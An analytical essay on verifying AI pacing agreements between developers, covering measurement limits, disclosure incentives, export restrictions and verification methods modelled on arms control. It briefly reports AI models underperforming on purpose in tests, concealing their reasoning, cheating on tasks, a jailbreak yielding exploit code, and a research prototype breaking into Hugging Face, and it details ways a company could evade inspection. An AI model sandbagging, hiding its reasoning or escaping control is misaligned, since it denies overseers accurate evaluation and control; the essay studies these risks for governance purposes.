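Measurements of single models are much less precise than these figures. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) gives METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, an early-2026 model, as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is 5.5 times the estimate. With error bars that wide, a test of one model could not detect the gap after three or six months, and the racer would be outside the range only after about nine months. Cotra explains that the test had few very long tasks and that the best models were near the limit of what it could measure. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) still described such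 capabilities as getting harder to measure.

The nine-month estimate is somewhat pessimistic. If two models attempt the same tasks, an unusually easy set raises both scores, so a tester can compare the models more precisely than their separate error bars suggest. Testing several successive models would also give the tester more evidence than testing just one.

On the other hand, the example assumes the rival can test the racer's newest model, which it usually can't. Suppose the racer used to release models immediately and now holds each one back for three months. A rival testing in month six would get the model from month three, which has a horizon of 86 hours. That matches the old trend for month six, so the rival would see nothing wrong. Meanwhile, the racer would be using a model with a 272-hour horizon for its research.

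The racer's lead grows by one month every month, so after three months the racer is three months ahead. According to Amodei, that is within the normal gap between the leading American developers. A suspicious rival at that point would have no good way to tell a secret speedup from an ordinary lead.

### The observability objection

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold has raised a problem for MAIM, the theory that states can deter one another by threatening sabotage. He argues that a state can deter only what it can observe, and that progress in AI is hard to observe. A state could miss a dangerous project until it is too late to stop it (a false negative), or mistake an ordinary project for a dangerous one and act against it (a false positive).

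Companies would face the same two errors. Anyone who watched OpenAI's data centers and releases in the spring of 2026 could have missed the change in its losses, a false negative. Anyone who saw the losses and announced that AI had taken over OpenAI's research could have made a false positive, because the change may have come from gw's backlog. Benchmarks can also exaggerate progress. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google report from real work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolations were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

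Without better evidence, a rival can miss fewer jumps only by accepting more false alarms, and vice versa. Because real jumps are rare, most alarms will be false even if the rival's tests are fairly good. Suppose that one new model in 20 represents a real jump, and that the tests flag 80% of real jumps and 10% of ordinary models. Out of 100 models, the tests would on average correctly flag 4 and wrongly flag 9.5. About 70% of the alarms would be false, and a company that acted on them would hurt itself.

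Defenders reply that Hendrycks and colleagues count on states using espionage and inspections rather than outward signs. A spy who can read training records sees the training loss when the developer does. Deterrence also doesn't require certain detection. A government that thinks it has a one-in-three chance of being caught and losing its most expensive data center may decide not to attempt a jump.

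This answer is fair for states with good intelligence services. But OpenAI can't lawfully read Anthropic's training records, and its sanctions are milder than sabotage, so it would need a higher chance of detection to deter anything. Even good access leaves more doubt than the defenders suggest. METR had eleven weeks, the records and the staff's cooperation, and it still wrote that much of the evidence it saw had several plausible interpretations. A spy with a few stolen files would have to interpret them without asking the engineers what they meant.

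## Do developers have reason to hide what their models can do?

*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) notes that AI companies have supplied most of the details about the technology and its risks. Companies choose what to disclose based partly on who will read it.

Investors want to hear about capability. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes an offering of 825 million shares at an expected $70 to $78 each, or about $58 billion to $64 billion in total. Few people would pay that for a company whose models had stopped improving. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the original prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core of the business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. Engineers like to work on the best models, but they also care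 about a company's reputation. Amodei writes that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that competitors became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits told them it was the reason.

Regulators may restrict a model because it is capable. Under a pacing agreement, rivals would have the same reason to object, since admitting to fast growth would mean admitting to a violation. Competitors also copy what they learn, even from disclosures meant for someone else. The redactions in two METR studies suggest how much this worries developers. When METR studied the risk from misaligned agents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI early in 2026, the companies redacted little that mattered to its conclusions, apart from some cases METR marked in the report. When it studied how fast Anthropic was improving its models, Anthropic redacted most of the best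 evidence. Developers seem much more willing to let outsiders describe what might go wrong with their models than how the models are getting better.

A company can also gain by exaggerating what its models can do. Some critics called the restricted release of Claude Mythos a marketing device that let Anthropic show off an ability while refusing general access on safety grounds, according to Long (龙) in the Chinese news report *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发*. So a rival can't assume that every hidden model is stronger than its developer admits.

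### Why silence can give a company away

Suppose an inspector grades every restaurant in a town, but each restaurant decides whether to display its grade. The restaurants with an A display it. Diners then assume that a restaurant displaying nothing got a B or worse, so the B restaurants display their grades too, to avoid being mistaken for a C. This continues until only the worst restaurants display nothing, and diners can infer that those restaurants got the lowest grade.

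The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of this argument, known as unraveling, in 1981. It requires that companies can stay silent but can't lie, that outsiders know the company has the information, and that disclosure itself doesn't harm the company. AI developers don't meet the last condition, because proving how fast their models are improving may mean revealing their methods. In *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983), the accounting scholar Robert Verrecchia showed that this kind of harm can stop the unraveling partway, leaving some companies silent.

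Suppose each developer's capability growth is a number x, spread evenly across developers from 0 (slow) to 1 (fast). Outsiders don't know x. Each developer wants to look restrained, so it wants outsiders' estimate of its x to be as low as possible. It can prove its x, but that means giving up secrets worth c to it. If nobody discloses, outsiders assume the average, 0.5, so developers well below 0.5 gain by proving their x. Outsiders then raise their estimate for those that stay silent, which gives more developers a reason to disclose.

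| Round | Estimate of a silent developer, c = 0 | Who discloses | Estimate of a silent developer, c = 0.2 | Who discloses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | Below 0.50 | 0.50 | Below 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.75 | Below 0.75 | 0.65 | Below 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.875 | Below 0.875 | 0.725 | Below 0.525 |
| End | 1 | Everyone | 0.80 | Below 0.60 |

To find the end point directly, call the cutoff t. The silent developers lie between t and 1, so their average is (1 + t)/2. A developer exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

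t + c = (1 + t)/2, which gives t = 1 − 2c

With c = 0.2, the cutoff is 0.6 and the top 40% stay silent. Outsiders assume a silent developer is at 0.8, the average for that group. A developer at 0.65 prefers that assumption to proving its true level, because proof would add a loss of 0.2 and bring its total to 0.85. It stays silent only to protect its secrets. But a developer at 0.99 also stays silent, so outsiders can't tell a capability jump from ordinary fast growth.

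The cutoff depends heavily on the cost, c. If c falls to 0.05, only the top 10% stay silent, and if it reaches 0.5, nobody discloses. Methods of proving compliance without revealing secrets could therefore matter a great deal.

Whether developers disclose also depends on their audience. If they want to impress investors, the faster companies disclose and the slowest 40% stay silent. A developer that cared only about investors would announce a jump in capability, at least if it could do so without giving away too much. But regulators and rivals can read a prospectus too, so real developers have to address them and investors at the same time.

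### What happened to the models that officials worried about

In June 2026 the U.S. government twice restricted the newest models from Anthropic, a leading developer. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both were built on the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos had fewer and was available only to selected partners working on cyber defense.

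On June 12, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from Mythos and Fable. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the letter gave no details of the national security concern. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. It restored Mythos for some American organizations after the government approved this on June 26, and Fable for all users on July 1.

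The trigger was the discovery by Amazon researchers of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code demonstrating how to exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes that this revealed any special ability, reporting that every model Anthropic tested, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Amazon sells Anthropic's models and builds its own, so this was close to a case of one developer's research leading to another's punishment. If Anthropic's account is right, the punishment was out of proportion to the finding.

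In the same post, Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5 could find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and nearly every human expert, and that Fable 5 gave attackers nothing unique. Both statements can be true because of the safeguards, but the first would appeal to a customer who wanted the best model, and the second to an official deciding whether to lift an order.

OpenAI's experience gives developers a clearer reason to be wary of disclosure. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that OpenAI previewed the model for the government before launch, then limited the launch to about 20 government-approved organizations at the government's request. Nolan reports that officials had judged the model's abilities similar to those that led to the restrictions on Anthropic. Earlier that month, President Trump had signed an executive order that promised a voluntary process for sharing models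 30 days before release and ruled out a de facto licensing regime. According to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*, OpenAI's executives said the voluntary process didn't exist yet.

Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the government cleared a broad launch of GPT-5.6 after tests by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. OpenAI released the model on July 9, about two weeks after the restrictions became public. Altman called the government's technical capabilities "impressive" and said OpenAI had made "many changes" after talking with officials, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026). A developer might reasonably accept a two-week delay to stay on good terms with the government, especially if officials would probably discover the model's abilities after release anyway.

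These restrictions gave developers more reason to keep a model inside the company than to lie about one they were selling. The government limited who could use Fable 5 and GPT-5.6, and a model that never reaches customers avoids that kind of limit while still helping with research. OpenAI already had such a model, a research prototype more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol, its best released model. The public learned about the prototype because it was one of the two systems that broke into Hugging Face in July. OpenAI said it had never intended to release the prototype and had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident.

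Developers may now keep more of their models internal. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) describes Anthropic's pause on general releases as a safety measure, but the pause also leaves rivals with less to test. Employees might still tell outsiders something about unreleased models. A week before the pause, staff at Anthropic and OpenAI publicly warned about models too powerful to release, according to *Staff at Anthropic and Open AI sound alarm on advanced models* (Farrell, 2026).

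### "Less than 2" and "about 2"

A developer can also mislead readers without hiding a model or writing anything false. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put the speedup from AI below a factor of 2. According to Brinsa, the company added in the private version that the true figure could plausibly be above 2, though it thought its central estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative.

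The difference mattered because 2 was the threshold in Anthropic's safety policy. METR found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed it, but *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking it hadn't. So Anthropic's conclusion was defensible, and METR objected mainly to how confident it sounded. An ordinary reader who applied the logic of unraveling and assumed the worst that "less than 2" allowed would have guessed a figure just below 2, which is what the private report contained.

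Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also describes a threshold for automated AI research that the company had updated since its previous report. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the change. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which covers the February report, had criticized Anthropic's argument for missing the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it. But a rival in a pacing agreement would object if a company could revise the limit it was being tested against.

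The August report is also evidence that developers don't hide everything they can. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that it somewhat improved his opinion of Anthropic, because the company volunteered a lot of new and sometimes alarming information. His view depends on Anthropic not silently leaving out the worst of it, which readers of the public version can't check.

### What Anthropic told investors

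In November, Anthropic announced in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. Zinner traces how the wording changed over three versions in about two weeks.

| Date | What Anthropic told investors about acceleration |
|---|---|
| October 26 | It might not identify a significant acceleration until afterward |
| November 2 | It had already failed to identify one in time in the past, and might "imminently meet" its threshold |
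| November 10 | It had met the threshold |

Under Anthropic's policy, a doubled pace meets the threshold only if automation plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling and the trend seems likely to bring still more acceleration. The company can count a doubling it expects as well as one it has observed. Anthropic based its November decision on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before, it had published a safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said that model did not appear to meet the threshold. The decision is compatible with that statement because it concerned the direction of the company's research rather than a single model.

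A company that waits for benchmark scores will always decide late, because the scores measure how productive past research was. Letting it act on its expectations can avoid that delay, but outsiders can't check those expectations. Anthropic did not specify which future models it had in mind, or how much acceleration it expected and when, and it kept its forecasts, among other material, out of METR's public assessment.

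Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page. Anthropic probably told investors because a company selling shares in the United States can be liable under securities law if its registration statement leaves out something important to buyers. Investors might also see faster research as good news.

Admitting this had fairly mild consequences for Anthropic. Its policy calls for recording critical development work, monitoring staff and AI systems for suspicious behavior, doing ambitious security research and reporting on the results. These are serious tasks, but they don't include pausing training. The policy recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally." If crossing the threshold had obliged the company to stop training, it would have had a strong reason to keep describing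 its progress as slightly less than double. A pacing agreement that relied on companies to report their own progress would give them the same reason to understate it.

### Copying through the front door

Even a model that anyone can buy may reveal more than its developer wants. In distillation, a company trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. OpenAI has accused the Chinese company DeepSeek of doing this with OpenAI's models. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using their models' outputs to build competing models.

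Outsiders can't easily tell how much distillation helps DeepSeek, because its own research also improves its models. If distillation helps a great deal, a strong model helps competitors catch up for as long as it is on sale, so its developer has a good commercial reason to sell it late, to fewer customers, or not at all. If distillation is only one factor, a developer gains less by withholding a model.

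Measures against copying also make policing harder. When OpenAI released its o1 model in 2024, it hid the model's full written reasoning from users and gave competitive advantage as one reason. Rivals could have used that reasoning to help train a copy, but also to help judge how the model reached its answers. A developer can't easily give competitors full access to check its model while stopping them from copying it, particularly when the same company wants to do both.

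### What the law makes developers disclose

A law can change developers' incentives by penalizing silence. In the earlier example, a penalty p raises the cutoff from 1 − 2c to 1 − 2c + 2p. With c at 0.2, a penalty of 0.1 halves the silent group to 20%, and a penalty of 0.2 eliminates it. A law can also lower c by letting developers report to an agency in confidence.

Existing laws do a little of both. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it places its strictest duties on developers earning over $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which lawmakers amended to follow California's law closely, takes effect in January 2027. In Europe, developers can show that they comply with the binding AI Act by following a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI.

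| Rule | What it asks for | Does it reach unreleased models? | Who sees the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | A safety framework, a report with each new frontier model, and notice of critical safety incidents, usually within 15 days | Yes. The largest developers must regularly summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use | The public sees frameworks and release reports. The state's Office of Emergency Services sees incident reports and internal-use summaries |
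| RAISE Act | Much the same, but notice of incidents within 72 hours | Largely as in California | The public and a new state office |
| EU code of practice | A safety framework, a detailed report on each model's risks, and notice of serious incidents | Only to a limited extent. The AI Act mainly covers models that a developer puts on the European market | The EU's AI Office, with summaries for the public where needed |

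None of these rules would let Google read Anthropic's reports on an unreleased model. California exempts the internal-use summaries from public records requests, and developers may remove trade secrets from what they publish. This confidentiality probably makes the reports more candid, but it also means rivals must rely on an agency to notice a problem and act on it.

The rules also cover risk rather than capability growth, so a developer could file an honest summary reporting low risk without mentioning that its progress had doubled. California forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is small for a company selling tens of billions of dollars in shares.

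European officials may hear about a model earlier, because a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model covered by the Act will pass 10²⁵ training operations, which can be before training ends. But all the leading models are well past that threshold, so officials would know that a large model was coming and very little about how capable it was. Anthropic has also promised the U.S. government earlier access to models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security. That promise is for testing before broad release, so it might not cover a model that Anthropic never meant to release.

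### What a low score proves

A rival without access to these reports might instead test whatever models it can reach. But AI models can perform below their real ability in a test, either because a developer arranged it or because of something they learned in training. Developers take this possibility seriously with their own models. Anthropic's August report includes among its limitations that its models might have stronger hidden abilities, and might recognize tests more often, than the company believes.

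METR had to consider the problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. Using AI to review the model's written reasoning helped METR conclude that GPT-5 was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose, and also revealed many cases of cheating. OpenAI also answered a checklist of questions about whether the results could be misleading, which increased METR's confidence in them, according to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025). A competitor testing the model as an ordinary customer would have had neither the full reasoning nor the answers.

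Reading a model's reasoning could also become less reliable. OpenAI measures how often a model can shape its reasoning when instructed to, as a proxy for its ability to conceal what it is thinking. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports that this rate rose from 0.4% for GPT-5.5 to 1.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which is still low but about three times as high.

A rival can therefore learn more from a high score than from a low one. Suppose a pacing agreement caps the score on some test at 70. If a competitor's model scores 82, and its developer didn't train it on the answers, the model has the ability and the developer has broken the cap. If it scores 61, the model may be within the cap, or its full ability may be hidden. A rival could use its own tests to support an accusation, but to confirm that a competitor was complying, it would need the kind of help METR got from OpenAI.

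## Can compliance be checked without giving away secrets?

An honest developer may have trouble proving it, because a low test score proves little and its training records contain its secrets. Governments have had the same problem with nuclear weapons for more than half a century. Each wants evidence that the others are keeping a treaty, but none wants to reveal how its weapons work or how an enemy could destroy them.

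### How arms control handles secrets

The 2010 New START treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. Each country regularly declared the number and location of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Satellites could check much of this, because silos and bombers are large and the treaty prohibited hiding them. But satellites can't count the warheads inside a missile's nose, so each side could also make up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory. Inspectors at a missile base chose a missile, and their hosts opened its nose and showed them the warheads under covers. The inspectors could count the covered objects without seeing their design.

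The inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a replacement. After the inspections stopped, the U.S. government said it could not certify that Russia was within the warhead limit, even though U.S. satellites were working as well as before.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. It can't keep an inspector in every storeroom, so it uses seals and cameras that show signs of tampering, and its inspectors return to examine them.

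Some devices let an inspector check one fact without seeing the underlying data. An inspector may want to know whether an object is a real warhead, but the radiation that would prove it also reveals the design. In the 1990s the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on instruments with an "information barrier", in which a sealed computer analyzed the radiation and showed the inspector only a green or a red light.

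In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a method that never records the secret. A beam of neutrons passes through the object onto a grid of detectors. If a genuine warhead lets 300 neutrons through to one detector and 700 to another, the host secretly loads those detectors beforehand with counts of 700 and 300 respectively, so a genuine warhead makes both read 1,000. A fake that lets 450 neutrons through to the first detector makes it read 1,150. The inspector randomly chooses which set of loaded detectors to use on the object and which to use on a warhead taken from a deployed missile, so the host can't adjust the counts to suit a fake. No treaty has yet used either kind of device to confirm that a warhead is genuine.

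The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly built an enormous biological weapons program, much of it in laboratories that passed as civilian. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Governments later spent years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, partly because it thought inspectors would expose biodefense work and drug companies' secrets while still missing violators.

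### Why good monitoring is hard to accept

That objection is one case of a general problem. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), argue that monitoring is the main obstacle to arms control. A state will accept a limit only if it can see enough of its rival's weapons to catch cheating, but showing that much may also expose the rival's weaknesses. If one side needs more monitoring than the other can safely allow, they can't reach an agreement, even if both would be better off with one. Coe and Vaynman find this problem among the great powers between the world wars, between the superpowers during the Cold War, and in Iraq after the Gulf War. Iraq had some reason to fear inspections. The American press reported in 1999 that U.S. intelligence had used U.N. inspections to eavesdrop on Iraq's military.

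Companies can tolerate some kinds of monitoring more easily than states can. Anthropic loses little by disclosing where its data centers are and how many chips they hold, because Google isn't going to attack them. Disclosing its algorithms is riskier. A better way to train a model may fit in a sentence, whereas a photograph of a missile base doesn't show anyone how to build a missile. The evidence that would best explain a capability jump is usually also the most worth copying, and Anthropic gave this as its reason for redacting so much of METR's report.

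### Counting chips and metering power

Most proposals for AI therefore start with hardware, which is hard to hide and gives away little. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, divide the task into four claims that an inspector must check:

- What the company declares about its use of chips is true.
- The declared work is within the rules.
- The company's known data centers do no other large-scale work.
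- The company has no hidden data centers.

A cheater will violate whichever claim is hardest to check. If inspectors would catch 90% of violations of three of the claims but only 30% of violations of the fourth, they will catch about 30% of violations overall.

Inspectors can start by counting chips. Each company registers its chips and their locations, and inspectors visit, compare serial numbers and set up cameras to check that no chips leave. Records from chipmakers show how many there should be. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips from the factory rather than searching for secret data centers, partly because a company could spread one training run over many small sites.

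A count of chips puts a ceiling on how much computing a company can do. Suppose it has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and gets 40% of that in practice:

100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁹) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

So the company could do a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the threshold for California's SB 53, in about a month. If it hid a tenth of its chips and used only those, the same run would take about 290 days. A chip count that is off by 10% could still be useful, because the other developers would have more than nine months to discover the violation.

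That margin shrinks as algorithms improve. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by about a factor of three each year. After two years at that rate, the hidden tenth could train a model as capable as the original in about 32 days.

Inspectors also need to know what the declared chips are doing. Electricity meters show when chips are busy but not how much useful work they do, and Baker and colleagues report that AI chips run at anywhere from under 1% to about 90% of their maximum speed. Their answer is compute accounting, which compares the time the chips were running with the time the declared work should have taken:

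chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (maximum operations per hour × share achieved)

Say the company declares one run of 10²⁶ operations during those 29 days. Its chips were on for about 69 million chip-hours, and at 40% of maximum speed the run would have used all of them. But if its engineers secretly reached 50%, the run took only about 56 million chip-hours, leaving roughly 14 million, enough for a hidden run a quarter as large.

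An inspector can close this gap by assuming that every company reaches 50%. An honest company that reaches only 40% would then seem to be hiding 14 million chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest that the inspector could help such a company become more efficient, but its competitors might object.

### Slowing the connections between chips

A network limit could prevent large training runs without anyone seeing a company's code. In an ordinary training run, thousands of chips work in groups. Each group processes part of the data and must share its corrections to the model with the other groups, and these corrections are as large as the model itself. A group that is only answering users' questions sends and receives only a little text. If the connections between groups are slow enough, the chips can answer questions but can't train a large model together.

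Scher and Thiergart work this out for Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta released in 2024, with groups of 128 chips.

| Use of the connection between groups | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 131 gigabytes |
| Training with methods that need far less communication | 13 megabytes |
| Answering users in text | 85 kilobytes |
| Suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |

The limit lets the text through but slows even the more efficient kind of training about a hundredfold. Loading the model onto the chips would also take about 75 days under the limit, so the proposal includes a switch that occasionally allows full speed, perhaps once every two days. Inspectors could check the cables and the switch in person and by camera. Companies would have trouble generating images and video under the limit, and better training methods might eventually get around it.

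For capability growth, a bigger problem is that the limit allows too much. In reinforcement learning, much of the computing is spent generating attempts at a task, which looks like answering questions. AI agents that do research also mostly read and write text. A company could therefore obey the limit while thousands of copies of its best model worked on its successor.

### Rerunning a sample of the work

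A company's own logs can show what its chips were doing, if someone can check that the logs are true. Repeating a whole training run would cost as much as the original, so the usual proposal is to repeat small parts of it:

1. During training, the company regularly saves a copy of the model (a checkpoint) and records the code and data it used between one checkpoint and the next.
2. It publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of each log. The fingerprint reveals nothing about the contents, but it will no longer match if the company changes the log later.
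3. An inspector picks a few intervals at random.
4. A computer that both sides trust starts from one checkpoint, repeats the work and compares the result with the next checkpoint.
5. Only the verdict leaves that computer.

A small sample can catch extensive cheating. If 300 entries in the log are false and the inspector checks 1% of all entries at random, the chance of catching at least one false entry is

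1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%

This is true whether the log has a hundred thousand entries or ten million. But the chance falls to 63% if only 100 entries are false, and to 26% if only 30 are.

A cheater would therefore try to keep the number of false entries low. Baker and colleagues describe how a company could join pieces of different training runs and present them as one. Only the intervals containing a join would fail to rerun correctly, so an inspector who checks 1% of the intervals has only a 1% chance of finding a single join. They suggest adding tests that take so little computation that they can cover every interval. A company might also write "training" code that just copies a finished model out of the data, and a rerun would reproduce that model perfectly. Even honest runs can come out slightly differently the second time, so the inspector has to decide how large a difference is suspicious.

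Sampling also can't reveal work that the company left out of the log. The inspector needs compute accounting to detect it, which is another reason the methods work better together.

### Computers that both sides trust

Rerunning the work requires a computer that can read a company's most valuable secrets without leaking them. One option is Confidential Computing, a security feature that some AI chips already have. Both sides read and approve a program in advance. The chip runs only that program on encrypted data, and it signs the result so that both sides know where it came from. The UK's AI Security Institute has piloted this technology with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined to run confidential safety tests.

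Baker and colleagues doubt that today's chips are secure enough to stop a determined state. Researchers working alone and on small budgets have broken the security features of leading companies' chips, and chipmakers often choose speed over security. Fixing this in the chips themselves could mean replacing them, which would cost $120 billion for 4 million chips at $30,000 each.

A cheaper option is a small, separate cluster of computers that each side guards against the other. The inspectors supply and operate the machines, so they know nobody has rigged the test. The company controls the building, blocks wireless signals and searches everyone who leaves. Data can go in freely, but only a few agreed words can come out. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, includes a shared data center of this kind in its plan for verifying rules on AI development.

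AI could also help to keep secrets. An AI auditor could read a company's code, report only whether the company had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Human inspectors will remember some of the code when they change jobs. Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear when AI agents will be reliable enough for this work.

### Asking the people who do the work

Employees may know about a violation that no meter can detect. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini. If 300 people know about a violation and each has an independent 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is about 95%. If the company tells only ten people, the chance falls to about 10%.

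An employer that watches its staff could find out who had talked to inspectors. Baker and colleagues suggest that all relevant employees regularly visit an office run by the inspectors, each for the same length of time, so that a visit doesn't reveal who has reported a violation. To protect trade secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on what the inspectors may ask. Financial rewards might also encourage employees to report violations. The U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission gives whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

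These methods need no new technology and cost little, but nobody knows how reliable they would be. They will probably become less reliable as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people will know what a company is doing.

### How soon the tools could be ready

Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 how long each method would take to design and put in place.

| Method | Time needed | Main obstacle |
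|---|---|---|
| Registering and counting chips | Under 1 year | Inspectors need access to data centers |
| Network limits | Under 2 years | Other hidden connections between chips |
| Recognizing work by its pattern of power and data use | Under 2 years | Inspectors must see the code whenever the work changes |
| Locating chips remotely by timing their replies | 2 to 4 years | Owners must not be able to extract a chip's secret key |
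| Rerunning samples of logged work | 1 to 5 years | Both sides must trust one computer |
| Tamper-proof devices attached to chips | 2 to 5 years | New hardware for a large share of the world's AI chips |

They had low confidence in these numbers, which assume political determination like that of the United States after the attacks of September 11, 2001. Harack and colleagues reached a similar view in 2025, judging that nobody could yet verify compliance with rules on the computations inside data centers, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible. Their estimate is more reassuring than it sounds because they deliberately made pessimistic assumptions, including rapid improvement in algorithms and easy training across many small sites.

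The effort so far has been small. Baker and colleagues found $4.1 million in grants in 2024 for work on tamper-proof devices, with another $2 million to $10 million expected in 2025 for related hardware. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, which appeared after the developers' employees asked for such tools in July 2026, describes two prototypes. Amodo is building a system that copies the data passing between chips and reruns part of the work, on one rack of Nvidia H200s. Lucid Computing, a startup, is testing verification methods on racks of H100 servers, while a government-funded team tries to defeat them and publishes the results, including the failures. Both firms would benefit if governments bought verification tools, and both projects are running on far fewer than 100,000 chips.

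### Progress that leaves few traces

Nearly all of these methods track computing, but a company's progress can speed up, as Anthropic's did, without its computing growing any faster. Better algorithms can come from tiny experiments. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips, or about 10²¹ operations in total. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would do that much work in 25 seconds. No accounting system is accurate enough to detect 25 missing seconds, and a researcher could instead use eight chips somewhere else.

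Many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail on a large scale, so researchers still have to find out which ones work there. Scher bases one of his most useful proposals on this. Inspectors, or software working for them, would review the code of every large training run for undeclared methods. A company might develop an idea in a secret laboratory, but the review would expose it when the company used the idea in its main data centers.

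Scher lists 28 measures. He thinks automated ones are best for known companies because they can protect secrets. An AI system could read a company's code and experiment logs and report only that a certain file contained prohibited research. Another could read what employees and AI agents ask the company's models to do, and flag requests for such research. Inspectors could also test new models for gains that the declared computing and methods don't explain. For secret projects, Scher relies on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies.

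These measures are for an international agreement that bans some research outright, under which an undeclared training method is a violation. A limit on the pace of progress would be harder to check, because companies could still invent new methods and an inspector would have to judge how much each one sped them up. Scher admits that nobody can yet predict well how a model's ingredients will affect its abilities, so an unexplained gain could only be a reason to investigate.

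Amodei proposes that companies wait before using a new model to help build the next one. Such a wait would be easier to verify than a limit on the speed of progress. One claim Amodo hopes to make provable is that a particular set of chips is running a particular model. If that works, a company could show that its research chips ran only the old model during the wait. Inspectors would still have to check that researchers weren't using the new model on chips set aside for customers.

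Scher concedes that the hardest problem is secret data centers, and that it gets worse as AI learns to do research. A secret project now needs both chips and rare experts, and the experts might talk. Once AI can do the research, the project needs only chips, and not very many. Copies of a model are also much harder to find than people. Most measures for tracking chip use work only on chips that inspectors already know about. Scher is uncertain how easily countries could verify such an agreement, and he warns that bad actors could use some of these measures for surveillance and political repression.

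### What rivals could run themselves

Developers could use some of these methods without anyone's permission. OpenAI can buy satellite photographs of Google's data centers and estimate how much power they use. Every developer could immediately start publishing fingerprints of its training logs. These would reveal nothing now, but an inspector could later use them to check that the company hadn't rewritten its records. Scher also suggests signed statements from at least five employees in different divisions that no prohibited research is under way. These are easy to collect, but he expects them to be useless against a capable cheater.

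Rivals also rent computers to one another. Musk's company supplies data-center capacity to Anthropic, so it knows how many of its own chips Anthropic is using and can measure their power and network traffic without reading any code. It can't see the chips Anthropic rents elsewhere, and Anthropic would have to agree to let it use the information to check compliance. If several companies exchanged current figures on each other's computing, they would also face the same antitrust problems as any agreement to monitor output.

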